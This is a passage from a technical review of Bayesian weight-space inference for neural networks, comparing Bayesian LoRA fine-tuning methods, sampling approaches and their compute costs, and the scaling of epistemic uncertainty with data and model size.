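Many of the gains in this section are small enough that luck in a single training run could matter. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured how much results vary between runs for small regression networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They repeated each experiment 50 times, with a new random training set and new starting weights each time. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed number. Lower scores are better.

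A single MAP network's score was least reliable at intermediate training set sizes. On a data set of bicycle rentals in Seoul, reliability was lowest at 100 training examples, where a single run's score typically differed from the average over all 50 runs by 93.6% of that average. Only 5.9% of single runs came within 10% of it. On a robot-arm data set, the low point was 500 examples, where the typical difference was 40.4%.

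Deep ensembles of five networks had similar peaks, while Monte Carlo dropout was much steadier. Bayes by Backprop was usually steady too, but on a protein data set a few runs diverged badly and raised its typical error to 560%. A benchmark that trains each method once on such data could therefore rank them in almost any order.

Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training loss. Their MAP and ensemble networks predict a mean and a variance for each input, and the usual loss for this can be unstable. The peaks largely disappeared with a modified loss. They found no such peaks in four classification tasks, so the 93.6% figure should not be applied to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

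Repeated runs of the image classifiers are more reassuring. The accuracy of Sommer and colleagues' ResNet-18 ensemble has a standard deviation of 0.24 points, far smaller than the 1.4-point gain from sampling. On ImageNet, SGD's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the 0.67-point lead for IVON's mean weights is less certain. Shen and colleagues report the GPT-2 perplexities without a spread across runs, which is understandable because one run can occupy eight GPUs for up to three days. All three perplexity differences favour IVON, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if the two optimisers were equally good.

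## Does weight-space inference improve fine-tuned language models?

Few people train a large language model from scratch, but many fine-tune one by training a pretrained model further on a small data set for a single task. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues argue in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) that the case for a weight posterior is much clearer for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Pretraining uses so much data that the resulting model is already reasonably well calibrated. Most of the fine-tuning sets they study have fewer than 10,000 examples, and models fine-tuned on small sets tend to become overconfident.

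The overconfidence comes from the training loss. Once a model answers every training question correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the logits larger. For a question with two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 2 to 6 lowers the loss on a correct answer from 0.127 to 0.002, but raises the loss on a wrong one from 2.13 to 6.00. If the model gets 70% of new questions right, its test NLL rises from 0.73 to 1.80, although its answers haven't changed.

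Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report this pattern on real tasks in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of Bayesian fine-tuning methods. On WinoGrande-S, where the model picks one of two words to fill a blank, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but also raised the NLL from 1.66 to 2.61. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy barely changed while the NLL rose from 1.75 to 4.76. However, fine-tuning improved both scores on a task about logic circuits, where the pretrained model did badly but could learn well.

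### Why the posterior goes on the adapters

LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a low-rank correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n_{\text{out}} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n_{\text{in}}}$$

The correction has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ weights. In the attention layers of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, both dimensions are 4,096. With $r = 8$, one adapter has

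$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

weights, against 16.8 million in the matrix it corrects. Adapting two matrices in each of the 32 layers, plus the output layer, takes about 4.5 million weights. A full covariance matrix would still have 20 trillion entries, but the cruder approximations become affordable.

Adapters also make the Gaussian prior more sensible. Setting $BA$ to zero gives back the pretrained model, so a prior centred on zero is centred on a network that already works. But the method treats more than 99.9% of the weights as known exactly, so an adapter posterior can't represent any uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining.

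### Five ways to build an adapter posterior

Yang and colleagues propose Laplace-LoRA, which fine-tunes the adapter as usual, then fits a Laplace approximation around its trained weights. For each adapter matrix, one of the two Kronecker factors is tiny, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the original weight matrix, so they store a low-rank version of it. They choose the prior variance by maximising an estimate of the probability of the training labels. This needs no validation data, which is useful when labels are scarce.

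*BLoB* (2024) learns the posterior during training, using a version of Bayes by Backprop. It learns a separate Gaussian for each entry of $A$ but a single value for each entry of $B$. Because $B$ has only $r$ columns, the full weight matrix varies randomly in only a small set of directions. The method also uses Flipout, which gives the examples in a batch different random weights with little extra computation.

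*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise with a single scale to a trained adapter. A binary search finds the largest scale that keeps performance on a reference data set within a chosen tolerance. The width of this "posterior" therefore depends mainly on the user's tolerance rather than on Bayes' rule.

IVON-LoRA replaces AdamW with the mean-field optimiser IVON and learns a Gaussian for every entry of both LoRA matrices. After training, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, 2025) prune the adapter by setting the 10% of its weights with the largest posterior variance to zero.

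In *Bayesian-LoRA*, from 2026, the random part is smaller still. Each adapter matrix depends on a 9 × 9 random matrix. Learned projections expand this small matrix to full size, and the method then adds a little more noise. A normalizing flow, which is a learned invertible transformation, lets the small matrix have a non-Gaussian distribution. On Llama-2-7B, the method adds 0.42 million weights, and training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

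### What "84% lower" leaves out

*Bayesian-LoRA* reports an ECE up to 84% lower than ordinary LoRA's, with the largest reduction on WinoGrande-S. It compares the methods on Llama-2-7B, using six sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions and three random seeds. The table gives the results on WinoGrande-S and the averages over all six sets.

| Method | WinoGrande-S accuracy | ECE | NLL | Six-set accuracy | ECE | NLL |
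|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.0% | 0.308 | 2.75 | 75.9% | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| LoRA, rescaled softmax | 67.0% | 0.128 | 0.68 | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 66.7% | 0.295 | 2.54 | 75.6% | 0.173 | 1.31 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.9% | 0.078 | 0.66 | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 69.1% | 0.094 | 0.63 | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 70.9% | 0.049 | 0.79 | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 |

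An ECE of 0.308 is so high that almost any correction reduces it by a large percentage. On WinoGrande-S, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE is 62% lower than the rescaled network's and 37% lower than Laplace-LoRA's. On the two ARC sets of school science questions, its ECE is higher than the rescaled network's. Averaged over the six sets, rescaling with one fitted constant achieves about 90% of Bayesian-LoRA's improvement in ECE and 95% of its improvement in NLL.

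On WinoGrande-S, always giving both words a probability of 0.5 would yield an NLL of 0.69. Bayesian-LoRA's NLL of 0.79 is worse than that, despite the lowest ECE in the column, so it must still make a few extremely confident mistakes. Laplace-LoRA and BLoB do only slightly better than 0.69, and Monte Carlo dropout does far worse.

The two ordinary LoRA rows differ by a point of accuracy on WinoGrande-S. Rescaling cannot cause this difference, so the rows presumably come from different training runs, which slightly weakens the comparison.

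### The accuracy gain comes from training, not averaging

BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA are about two points more accurate than ordinary LoRA, a gain that rescaling could not produce. In five runs with Llama-3.2-3B on the same six tasks, Cong and colleagues scored the mean weights separately from the average over samples.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
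| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean weights | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, 10 samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

Averaging over samples made BLoB less accurate and left IVON-LoRA's accuracy about the same. It improved calibration, but for both methods the mean weights alone gave most of the improvement in NLL over AdamW. As with Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 models, noisy training seems to find better weights, which one can use without any posterior.

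Part of IVON-LoRA's lead may not come from variational training either. Pruning improved its calibration considerably, and the AdamW baseline had neither pruning nor weight decay. The comparison also lacks a rescaled AdamW network, the baseline most likely to close the gap in ECE and NLL.

An ablation in *Bayesian-LoRA* suggests a larger role for the posterior's width. When the researchers shrank the noise almost to zero on the science questions of OpenBookQA, the scores matched those of ordinary LoRA, with an ECE of 0.098 and an NLL of 0.70. With the noise restored but no flow, the ECE fell to 0.058 and the NLL to 0.58. Adding the flow lowered the NLL to 0.49. The noise therefore matters, but it was present in both training and prediction, so the ablation doesn't show in which of the two it helped.

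### Cold posteriors in the settings files

IVON-LoRA replaces the number of training examples in IVON's formula for the posterior width with an "effective sample size" $\lambda$. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, an earlier version of the work, explain that setting $\lambda$ to the true number of examples targets the Bayesian posterior and that larger values target a colder one. The 2025 experiments set $\lambda$ to 500,000 for the three smaller datasets and 1,000,000 for the others, but these values are reported only among the hyperparameters in the appendix.

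WinoGrande-S has 640 training questions. A $\lambda$ of 500,000 therefore corresponds to

$$T = \frac{640}{500{,}000} \approx 0.0013$$

With IVON-LoRA's starting curvature of 0.005, and ignoring weight decay, each adapter weight starts with a standard deviation of 0.02. With the true sample size, it would be 0.56. The starting curvature is also tuned, and it still has a weight of 0.37 in the running average after the 5,000 training steps. The 2024 paper recommends using the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps training stable, which suggests that training often fails at $T = 1$.

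The temperature can change again at prediction time. Cong and colleagues took adapters trained on OpenBookQA and tested them on five college-level subjects. Dividing the posterior variance by 5 raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% and barely changed the ECE, from 0.120 to 0.121. Using only the mean weights gave an accuracy of 42.4%. These differences are small compared with standard errors of up to 2.0 points on individual subjects, but they are no reason to prefer the wider posterior.

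Bayesian-LoRA narrows its posterior in other ways. It multiplies the penalty for distance from the prior by 0.2 divided by the number of steps per epoch. This means $T = 0.2$ if the code sums the data loss over each batch, as the published algorithm does. With batches of 16, averaging the loss instead, as software often does by default, would give $T = 3.2$, a warm posterior. A separate cap keeps the extra noise in the adapter weights below 3% of what the prior assumes, regardless of the data. Training also uses label smoothing, which by itself discourages extreme confidence.

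Laplace-LoRA comes closest to an ordinary posterior, since it tunes the prior variance rather than a temperature. It has the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE in the six-dataset comparison, with little or no gain in accuracy.

### Could a cheaper remedy do as well?

Samplawski and colleagues tested BLoB and training-free Bayesianization against rescaling on OpenBookQA, using models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and found rescaling competitive. They argue that fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on many of the usual test sets. On ARC-Challenge, for example, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On such a task, Bayesian fine-tuning uses a lot of computation mainly to calibrate a model that was already accurate. When they enlarged the WinoGrande training set, all the methods came to perform similarly, as one would expect if more data narrow the posterior and leave less to average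 over.

Stochastic weight averaging is another option that takes little compute. It averages the weights from several points late in training into one network, so prediction takes a single pass. In the 2024 comparison by Cong and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, it cut the average NLL from 2.24 to 0.73 and the ECE from 0.218 to 0.131. IVON-LoRA with ten samples had a better ECE, 0.106, but a much worse NLL, 1.11. The two had similar accuracy, at 77.2% and 77.8%.

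Early stopping should also help, because the logits keep growing after accuracy has levelled off. Yang and colleagues evaluated their model every 1,000 steps and concluded that Laplace-LoRA is likely to help even at the best stopping point. *Bayesian-LoRA* states that it stopped every method at its lowest validation NLL. That is hard to reconcile with ordinary LoRA's final NLL of 2.75 on a two-way choice, where guessing scores 0.69. But the researchers checked only every second epoch, so the model may have overfitted before the first check.

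Learning rate and weight decay matter about as much as the choice of method. Tuning these two settings for Bayesian-LoRA lowered its NLL on WinoGrande-S from 0.79 to 0.55 and raised its accuracy by two points. On the larger WinoGrande-M, accuracy also rose by two points, but ECE worsened from 0.030 to 0.079. These changes are larger than most of the differences between the Bayesian methods. The researchers didn't report the same search for the baselines.

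The most useful comparison would be with an ensemble of separately trained adapters. The adapters share the frozen model, so each adds only about 4.5 million weights to storage, though training three takes three times as long as training one. *Bayesian-LoRA* reports the resources such an ensemble needs but not its scores. It does report scores for an ensemble of checkpoints from a single run, whose average ECE of 0.152 is barely better than ordinary LoRA's. Checkpoints from one run are probably too similar in their predictions to stand in for independent adapters.

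Rescaling also requires less computation at prediction time, since it needs only one pass through the model. With four samples, Bayesian-LoRA takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary LoRA, and BLoB takes 6.3 times as long. Laplace-LoRA takes 4.4 times as long.

The case for a posterior is stronger when the test questions differ from the training questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* trained models on OpenBookQA and tested them on computer science, engineering, law and health. Averaged over the four subjects, the Bayesian-LoRA method had a modest advantage, with an ECE of 0.152 and an NLL of 1.28, against 0.182 and 1.41 for the rescaled network. Giving each of the four answer options a probability of 0.25 yields an NLL of 1.39, so the rescaled network did slightly worse than this uniform baseline and Laplace-LoRA only matched the baseline. BLoB did much worse, at 1.79.

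### Sampling 218 million weights of Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, sampled the weights of a whole layer rather than adapters. They fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3, 218 million of its 8 billion weights, on science textbooks, running ten SGHMC chains in parallel and keeping the final network from each. This method is a deep ensemble with noise added to each member's training, so that the members would sample the posterior if the chains ran long enough.

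The test used 100 scientific statements with the last word removed, in English and in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. The score for each statement was either the total entropy of the averaged prediction or its epistemic part:

$$\text{epistemic} = \text{entropy of the average} - \text{average of the entropies}$$

If two networks each give probability 0.9 to a different one of two words, their average is an even split with entropy 0.693. Each network's own entropy is 0.325, so the epistemic part is the difference, 0.368. If both networks are evenly split, the average has the same entropy but the epistemic part is zero. Separating out the epistemic part is useful for text because many sentences have several good continuations, so high entropy alone doesn't signal ignorance.

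| Model | Score | Area under ROC curve | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One network, SGD | total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| One SGHMC chain | total | 0.85 | 4.28 |
| One SGHMC chain | epistemic | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten parallel chains | epistemic | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Detection of the Samoan statements improved from 0.80 to 0.95, while the loss on English worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. The SGD loss has a standard deviation of 0.14 over four seeds, so the worse loss may be noise, but it is still a poor result for an average of ten networks. By Jensen's inequality, the sampled networks' average loss must have been at least 4.40, so they were probably worse than the SGD network even before their predictions were averaged.

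The single chain scored 0.17, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, because its samples disagreed less about Samoan than about English. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed in one mode. The useful disagreement therefore came from running separate chains. An ordinary deep ensemble also uses separate runs, but they did not test one on Llama 3. They note that the added noise becomes very small with large data sets, so ordinary ensembles already come close to separate chains.

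Their experiment on film reviews gives some evidence that the noise helps. With the CNN-LSTM from earlier studies, parallel chains got worse as the temperature fell towards zero, where the noise disappears and the chains become an ordinary ensemble. Cooling helped the Gaussian approximations a great deal but SGHMC very little, which fits the view that crude approximations cause much of the cold posterior effect. However, that network has only 2.7 million weights, far fewer than most language models.

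Sommer and Rügamer list the Llama 3 result among their evidence that sampling matches or beats strong baselines. But the baseline in this experiment is a single network trained with SGD, and detecting that a text is in Samoan is not a demanding test.

Duffield and colleagues also used a posterior without averaging over it. They fine-tuned a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 on one book after another, using a Laplace approximation from each book as the prior for the next. This prior keeps the weights that mattered for earlier books close to their old values. Loss on those books stayed low, whereas it rose with ordinary training. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a penalty that holds every weight equally close to its old value, which would be a fair control.

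### What multiple choice leaves untested

A multiple-choice test uses the model's probabilities for a few fixed answers. In open-ended generation, an answer can be worded in many ways and the model generates it token by token, so the networks' predictions should be averaged differently. If half the posterior favours one complete answer and half favours another, averaging the probabilities with the same weights at every token can produce a mixture that neither half would generate. The correct calculation reweights the networks after each token according to how well they predicted the text so far. Drawing one network from the posterior and using it to generate the whole answer has the same effect.

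Cong and colleagues did this with Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and took a majority vote on the final number. AdamW reached 66.9%, and IVON-LoRA's mean weights reached 68.3%. Taking eight solutions from each of four sampled networks reached 68.7%, which is about five more correct answers than the mean weights gave on the 1,319 test problems. They report a larger gain, 3.7%, with 512 solutions from 64 networks. On a Python coding task, AdamW was slightly ahead on two of the four measures. None of these results test calibration, because the vote gives an answer without a probability.

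*Bayesian-LoRA* measures calibration on longer text, and its evidence about the baselines is mixed. It reports the following results on MATH, a set of harder problems, for a model with 14 billion weights and one with 30 billion that uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

| Method | 14B: answers correct | NLL | ECE | 30B: answers correct | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 2.17 | 0.122 | 61.8% | 1.10 | 0.090 |
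| Rescaled softmax | 49.9% | 1.96 | 0.107 | 61.7% | 1.02 | 0.089 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 49.8% | 0.81 | 0.071 | 61.8% | 0.90 | 0.071 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1% | 0.51 | 0.058 | 61.9% | 0.72 | 0.063 |

Here rescaling recovers little of the gain, unlike on the multiple-choice sets, but the researchers may have fitted the scaling constant poorly. On WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles, their rescaled model had a higher validation NLL than the original (1.78 against 1.76). A constant chosen to minimise that loss could not raise it, because a constant of 1 leaves the model unchanged.

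The NLL and ECE on MATH also measure the model's written reasoning, apparently token by token. A model can be well calibrated about the next token of a solution and still be far too confident in a wrong final answer. The same limitation applies to the paper's test on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Ordinary LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA each solved 24 problems, and the ECE of the reasoning was 0.113 with ordinary LoRA and 0.053 with Bayesian-LoRA.

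## What limits weight-space inference at foundation-model size?

The adapter posteriors in the previous section leave out nearly all of a language model's weights, mainly because a posterior over all of them takes too much compute or memory. The problem can arise in training, storage or prediction, and the remedies differ for each. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 is large enough to show these differences, though many language models are far larger.

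### The arithmetic for 8 billion weights

One copy of the model takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so 100 posterior samples take 1.6 TB. A Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix has

$$(8 \times 10^9)^2 = 6.4 \times 10^{19}$$

entries, or 128 exabytes at the same precision. A diagonal covariance needs only one extra number per weight, which doubles the model to 32 GB.

The table compares typical versions of each method. A "run" is one full training run of the model, and a "pass" is one evaluation of the network on an input.

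| Method | Training | Storage | Passes per prediction | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 run | 16 GB | 1 | none |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 runs | 80 GB | 5 | training |
| One sampling chain, 100 samples | about 2 runs | 1.6 TB | 100 | prediction |
| Mean-field Gaussian, 10 draws | about 1.2 runs | 32 GB | 10 | prediction |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace, 10 draws | 1 run plus curvature | at least 48 GB | 10 | prediction |
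| Full-covariance Laplace | 1 run plus curvature | 128 exabytes | not feasible | storage |
| Mean-field Gaussian on adapters, 10 draws | 1 fine-tuning run | about 16 GB | 10 | prediction |

Mean-field training needs little extra memory. IVON keeps two running averages for each weight, as Adam does, and one of them gives the posterior width. The last row shows that adapters solve the storage problem, but prediction still requires a pass through the whole frozen model for each draw.

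Storing 100 weight samples (1.6 TB) on disk is cheap, but a model has to be in fast memory while it runs. Suppose an accelerator has 80 GB of memory and reads 3 TB per second. To generate one token for one user, it must read every weight once, which takes about 5 milliseconds for a single 16 GB network. A hundred samples fill 20 accelerators, and each takes about 27 milliseconds to read its share, so each token takes about five times as long and requires twenty times as much hardware.

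Using several sampled networks requires no extra passes if an application needs several answers anyway, as in the majority vote that Cong and colleagues took over 32 solutions. Each solution takes the same number of passes whichever sampled network generates it.

### Sampling has become cheaper than using the samples

Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training, but that running each chain from a good starting point now takes about as long as the optimisation that found that point. Prediction is the larger problem, because it can take up to 1,000 times as long with a recent sampled network as with one ordinary network, even when the forward passes are spread over ten processor cores.

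In one of their own examples, a small regression task about aerofoils, a single chain with 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to produce. But using all the samples takes 1,000 passes per prediction, compared with 35 for the ensemble.

They recommend storing nearly all samples and deciding later which to use, except for extremely large networks. They argue that an organisation able to train a model like GPT-5 can also afford the disks to store many copies of it. This answers the objection about storage, but not the one about memory and passes. The largest network in their survey has 73 million weights, apart from Llama 3, where the chains covered 218 million of the weights. Sampling an 8-billion-weight model for "about as long as the initial optimisation" would mean a second pretraining run.

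### How many weights need to be random?

A partially stochastic network keeps a distribution over some of its weights and a single value for each of the others. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, proved that very few random weights can be enough. Their proof starts from the fact that anyone can sample a label $y$ for an input $x$ by feeding independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ into a suitable function:

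$$y = \tilde f(\eta, x), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

For example, suppose $y$ is a waiting time with an exponential distribution and mean $m(x)$. Let $\eta$ be a standard Gaussian variable and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. Then $\Phi(\eta)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so $\tilde f(\eta, x) = -m(x) \ln(1 - \Phi(\eta))$ has the same distribution as $y$.

A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, including $\tilde f$ if it is continuous. Random biases in a hidden layer supply the noise the network needs. For an $n$-dimensional output, $n$ random biases are enough, with every other weight fixed. The network must also preserve the input, and a layer of limited width with only random weights can destroy information about it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks whose weights are all random.

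The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also does not cover epistemic uncertainty, since the noise in the example represents the natural spread of waiting times, which would remain with unlimited data. The theorem adds little for classifiers, including language models predicting the next token, because a deterministic network can already output any class probabilities. It therefore removes one argument for making all the weights random, but gives no reason to expect that a few random weights will reproduce the disagreement among networks sampled from a full posterior.

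In small regression tasks with HMC, sampling more of the weights improved predictions at first, then stopped helping. When the test inputs came from a range missing from the training data, doing so helped at first but eventually made predictions worse. Sharma and colleagues used a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 and got slightly better NLL by treating only the input and output layers as random than by treating the whole network as random, with 900 times fewer random weights. They also tried mean-field inference on a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large image classifier.

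| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

The fully random network did worse than deterministic training, so beating it is a low bar. Only the version with a random last block and output layer clearly improved on deterministic training's NLL, and it was no more accurate. Rescaling the softmax might have improved NLL as much, but the comparison has no rescaled baseline. Mean-field error may also explain part of the pattern, since Odgers and colleagues found that the excess predictive variance grows with the number of weights the approximation covers.

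Sharma and colleagues argue that the strict Bayesian case for giving every unknown weight a distribution doesn't matter in practice, because nobody can compute that distribution accurately enough. They re-examined the three HMC chains from the 61-million-pass experiment and found that all three predicted the same class for 90% of CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Artificial chains made by resampling a single chain agreed on more than 94% of images, with or without corruption. Each real chain had therefore missed part of the posterior that mattered for unfamiliar images.

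### Where the random weights sit

The cost of a prediction depends less on how many weights are random than on where they are. If only the last layer is random, all samples share the computation up to that layer. Take a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Its last layer has 524 million weights, about 6.6% of 8 billion, so 100 samples cost

$$1 + 99 \times 0.066 \approx 7.5$$

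passes instead of 100. If the random weights are in the input layer, nothing can be shared, and 100 samples take 100 full passes.

Even this last layer is too large for some approximations. A Kronecker-factored covariance needs a 128,000 × 128,000 matrix for the outputs, which has 16 billion entries, twice the number of weights in the whole model. A last-layer posterior also cannot represent uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

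Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, test another way to share computation. They train an ordinary network, run a small Bayesian network beside it and add the two outputs. Each prediction takes one pass through the ordinary network and many through the small one. They also try placing random weights either in the output layer or on the most important units of every layer. Their test networks have about 2,700 weights, of which 13 or 46 are Bayesian, and fit 100 points on a sine curve. The design would suit a large frozen model, but a result at this size provides little evidence about whether a small network can represent a large model's uncertainty.

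*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Touré and Stephens, 2026) keeps every layer random but writes each weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two thin matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Unlike LoRA, this method has no frozen base matrix and trains from scratch. Sharing a row of $A$ or $B$ gives weights correlations that an ordinary mean-field posterior cannot represent.

On film-review sentiment, their four-layer transformer needed 1.5 million parameters, against 19.8 million for the usual mean-field version and 9.9 million for a deterministic network. Its NLL was 0.527, better than the mean-field version's 0.552 but worse than the deterministic network's 0.490. In a controlled comparison, it used half the memory of the mean-field version, but each epoch was only 9% faster.

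An ensemble of five such low-rank networks did much better, with an NLL of 0.415 and about 7.4 million parameters in total. This NLL was better than the 0.434 of an ordinary deep ensemble. However, the networks are smaller because of their low rank, which a deterministic network could also have, and Touré and Stephens list no deterministic low-rank network among their baselines.

### Linearised predictions and distillation

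The linearised Laplace method can avoid sampling altogether. For a two-class problem, it gives the difference between the logits a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. A standard approximation to the averaged probability is

$$p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

This rescales the softmax with a different temperature for each input. Suppose the trained network gives each of two inputs a probability of 0.95. If the logit variance is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second, the first probability stays at 0.95 and the second drops to 0.79.

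Linearisation computes the variance from the gradient of each output with respect to the random weights. A gradient through a whole network takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so a question with four possible answers takes about nine passes, including the initial forward pass. That is close to the compute needed for ten samples. A full next-token prediction would need 128,000 gradients, one for each token in the vocabulary. Linearisation therefore takes little compute only when there are few classes or the random weights are near the output, where backpropagation covers only a few layers.

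Distillation shifts computation from prediction back to training. The simplest version averages the predictions of many posterior samples on a set of inputs, then trains one new network to reproduce the averages. The new network needs only a single pass per prediction, but its output doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. In the toy case from the first section, a distilled network would output the average of 0.69 whether the two weight settings gave different predictions or both gave 0.69.

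Sommer and Rügamer prefer to compress the samples into a smaller, more informative set, possibly weighted unequally, which would preserve some disagreement among them. They suggest importance sampling or generative models of network weights for this, and call such compression the next important research direction. Any such method also has to choose the inputs or scores on which the small set should match the large one, and a good match on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee one on unfamiliar inputs.

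### Measuring what is left to gain

A posterior whose samples all made the same predictions would be of little use, even if it took no compute to obtain. Researchers usually measure disagreement between samples by the epistemic part of the entropy, defined in the previous section. This is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from learning the right weights.

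The measure also approximates the benefit of averaging. Suppose two equally probable weight settings give class A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The epistemic part is 0.0051. If one of the two settings is correct, averaging lowers the expected log loss by the same 0.0051 compared with picking one at random. The two quantities are nearly equal whenever the disagreement is small. As with Jensen's inequality, however, the gain is over a random posterior sample, not over a well-trained single network.

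The measure assumes that total uncertainty splits cleanly into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, but on image tasks the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. The aleatoric estimate often falls as the training set grows, though it should not. The result also depends on the approximation, since predictions sampled with dropout can disagree with each other more or less than those of a deep ensemble on the same image.

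Disagreement between networks also has less effect on their predicted probabilities when they are confident. For two classes, a small variance $v$ in the logit difference produces a variance of about $[p(1-p)]^2\, v$ in the probability $p$. The factor multiplying $v$ is 0.0625 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$, so the same spread in the logits produces a variance more than 600 times smaller at the higher confidence. A score may therefore fall because the networks have become more confident, even if the posterior has not narrowed.

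### Does more data use up the disagreement?

In classical models, it does. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, derive that the epistemic part in Bayesian linear regression falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Averaged over inputs like the training data, their expression becomes

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} \approx \frac{P}{2N}$$

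for $P$ weights. If this held for a language model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, it would be 0.0003 per token. The largest GPT-2 model in the experiments by Shen and colleagues had a loss of about 2.5 per token, so averaging would barely matter. For 4.5 million adapter weights and the 640 questions of WinoGrande-S, the formula gives about 3,500, which is impossible for a two-way choice and means only that the data are far too few to determine the weights. Networks violate the assumptions behind the formula, but it shows why pretraining and fine-tuning are such different cases.

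Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a low-resolution ImageNet, and estimated uncertainty with dropout, deep ensembles and several posterior approximations. In most cases, uncertainty fell with the number of training examples $N$ roughly as a power law, $N^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma < 0$. They conclude that even large data sets typically leave non-negligible epistemic uncertainty.

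That conclusion depends heavily on the exponent. A thousand times more data reduces the uncertainty by a factor of 1,000 if $\gamma = -1$, by 32 if $\gamma = -0.5$ and by only 4 if $\gamma = -0.2$. Rosso and colleagues found that the exponents vary unpredictably with experimental design. Uncertainty even rose with more data for one combination of dropout and an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss.

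Many of the CIFAR curves also use just four subsets, from 25% to 100% of the data, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a fourfold range on a logarithmic plot. The strongest test of extrapolation used a tiny network on a toy problem with up to a million points, where HMC followed the predicted trend. For the large networks, most of the evidence comes from dropout at a fixed rate. Its uncertainty need not shrink with more data, so some of what remains may come from the method rather than a lack of data.

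Their language experiments are inconclusive. A small GPT-2 model trained on modular addition showed a clear decline in uncertainty, but only after very long training. When they fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, and fitted a Laplace approximation to its LoRA adapters, uncertainty stayed flat regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data. They suggest that pretraining had already used so much data that the small additional sets made no visible difference. That may be right, but the flat curve could also mean that the adapter posterior was not measuring epistemic uncertainty.

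### Collapse in larger networks

If models grow along with their training sets, the disagreement could in principle persist. Rosso and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty rose with the size of ResNets under IVON, stayed about flat under dropout, and fell slowly with size in Vision Transformers. The exponent for the transformers was below 0.2 in magnitude, so doubling the model's size reduced uncertainty by at most 13%.

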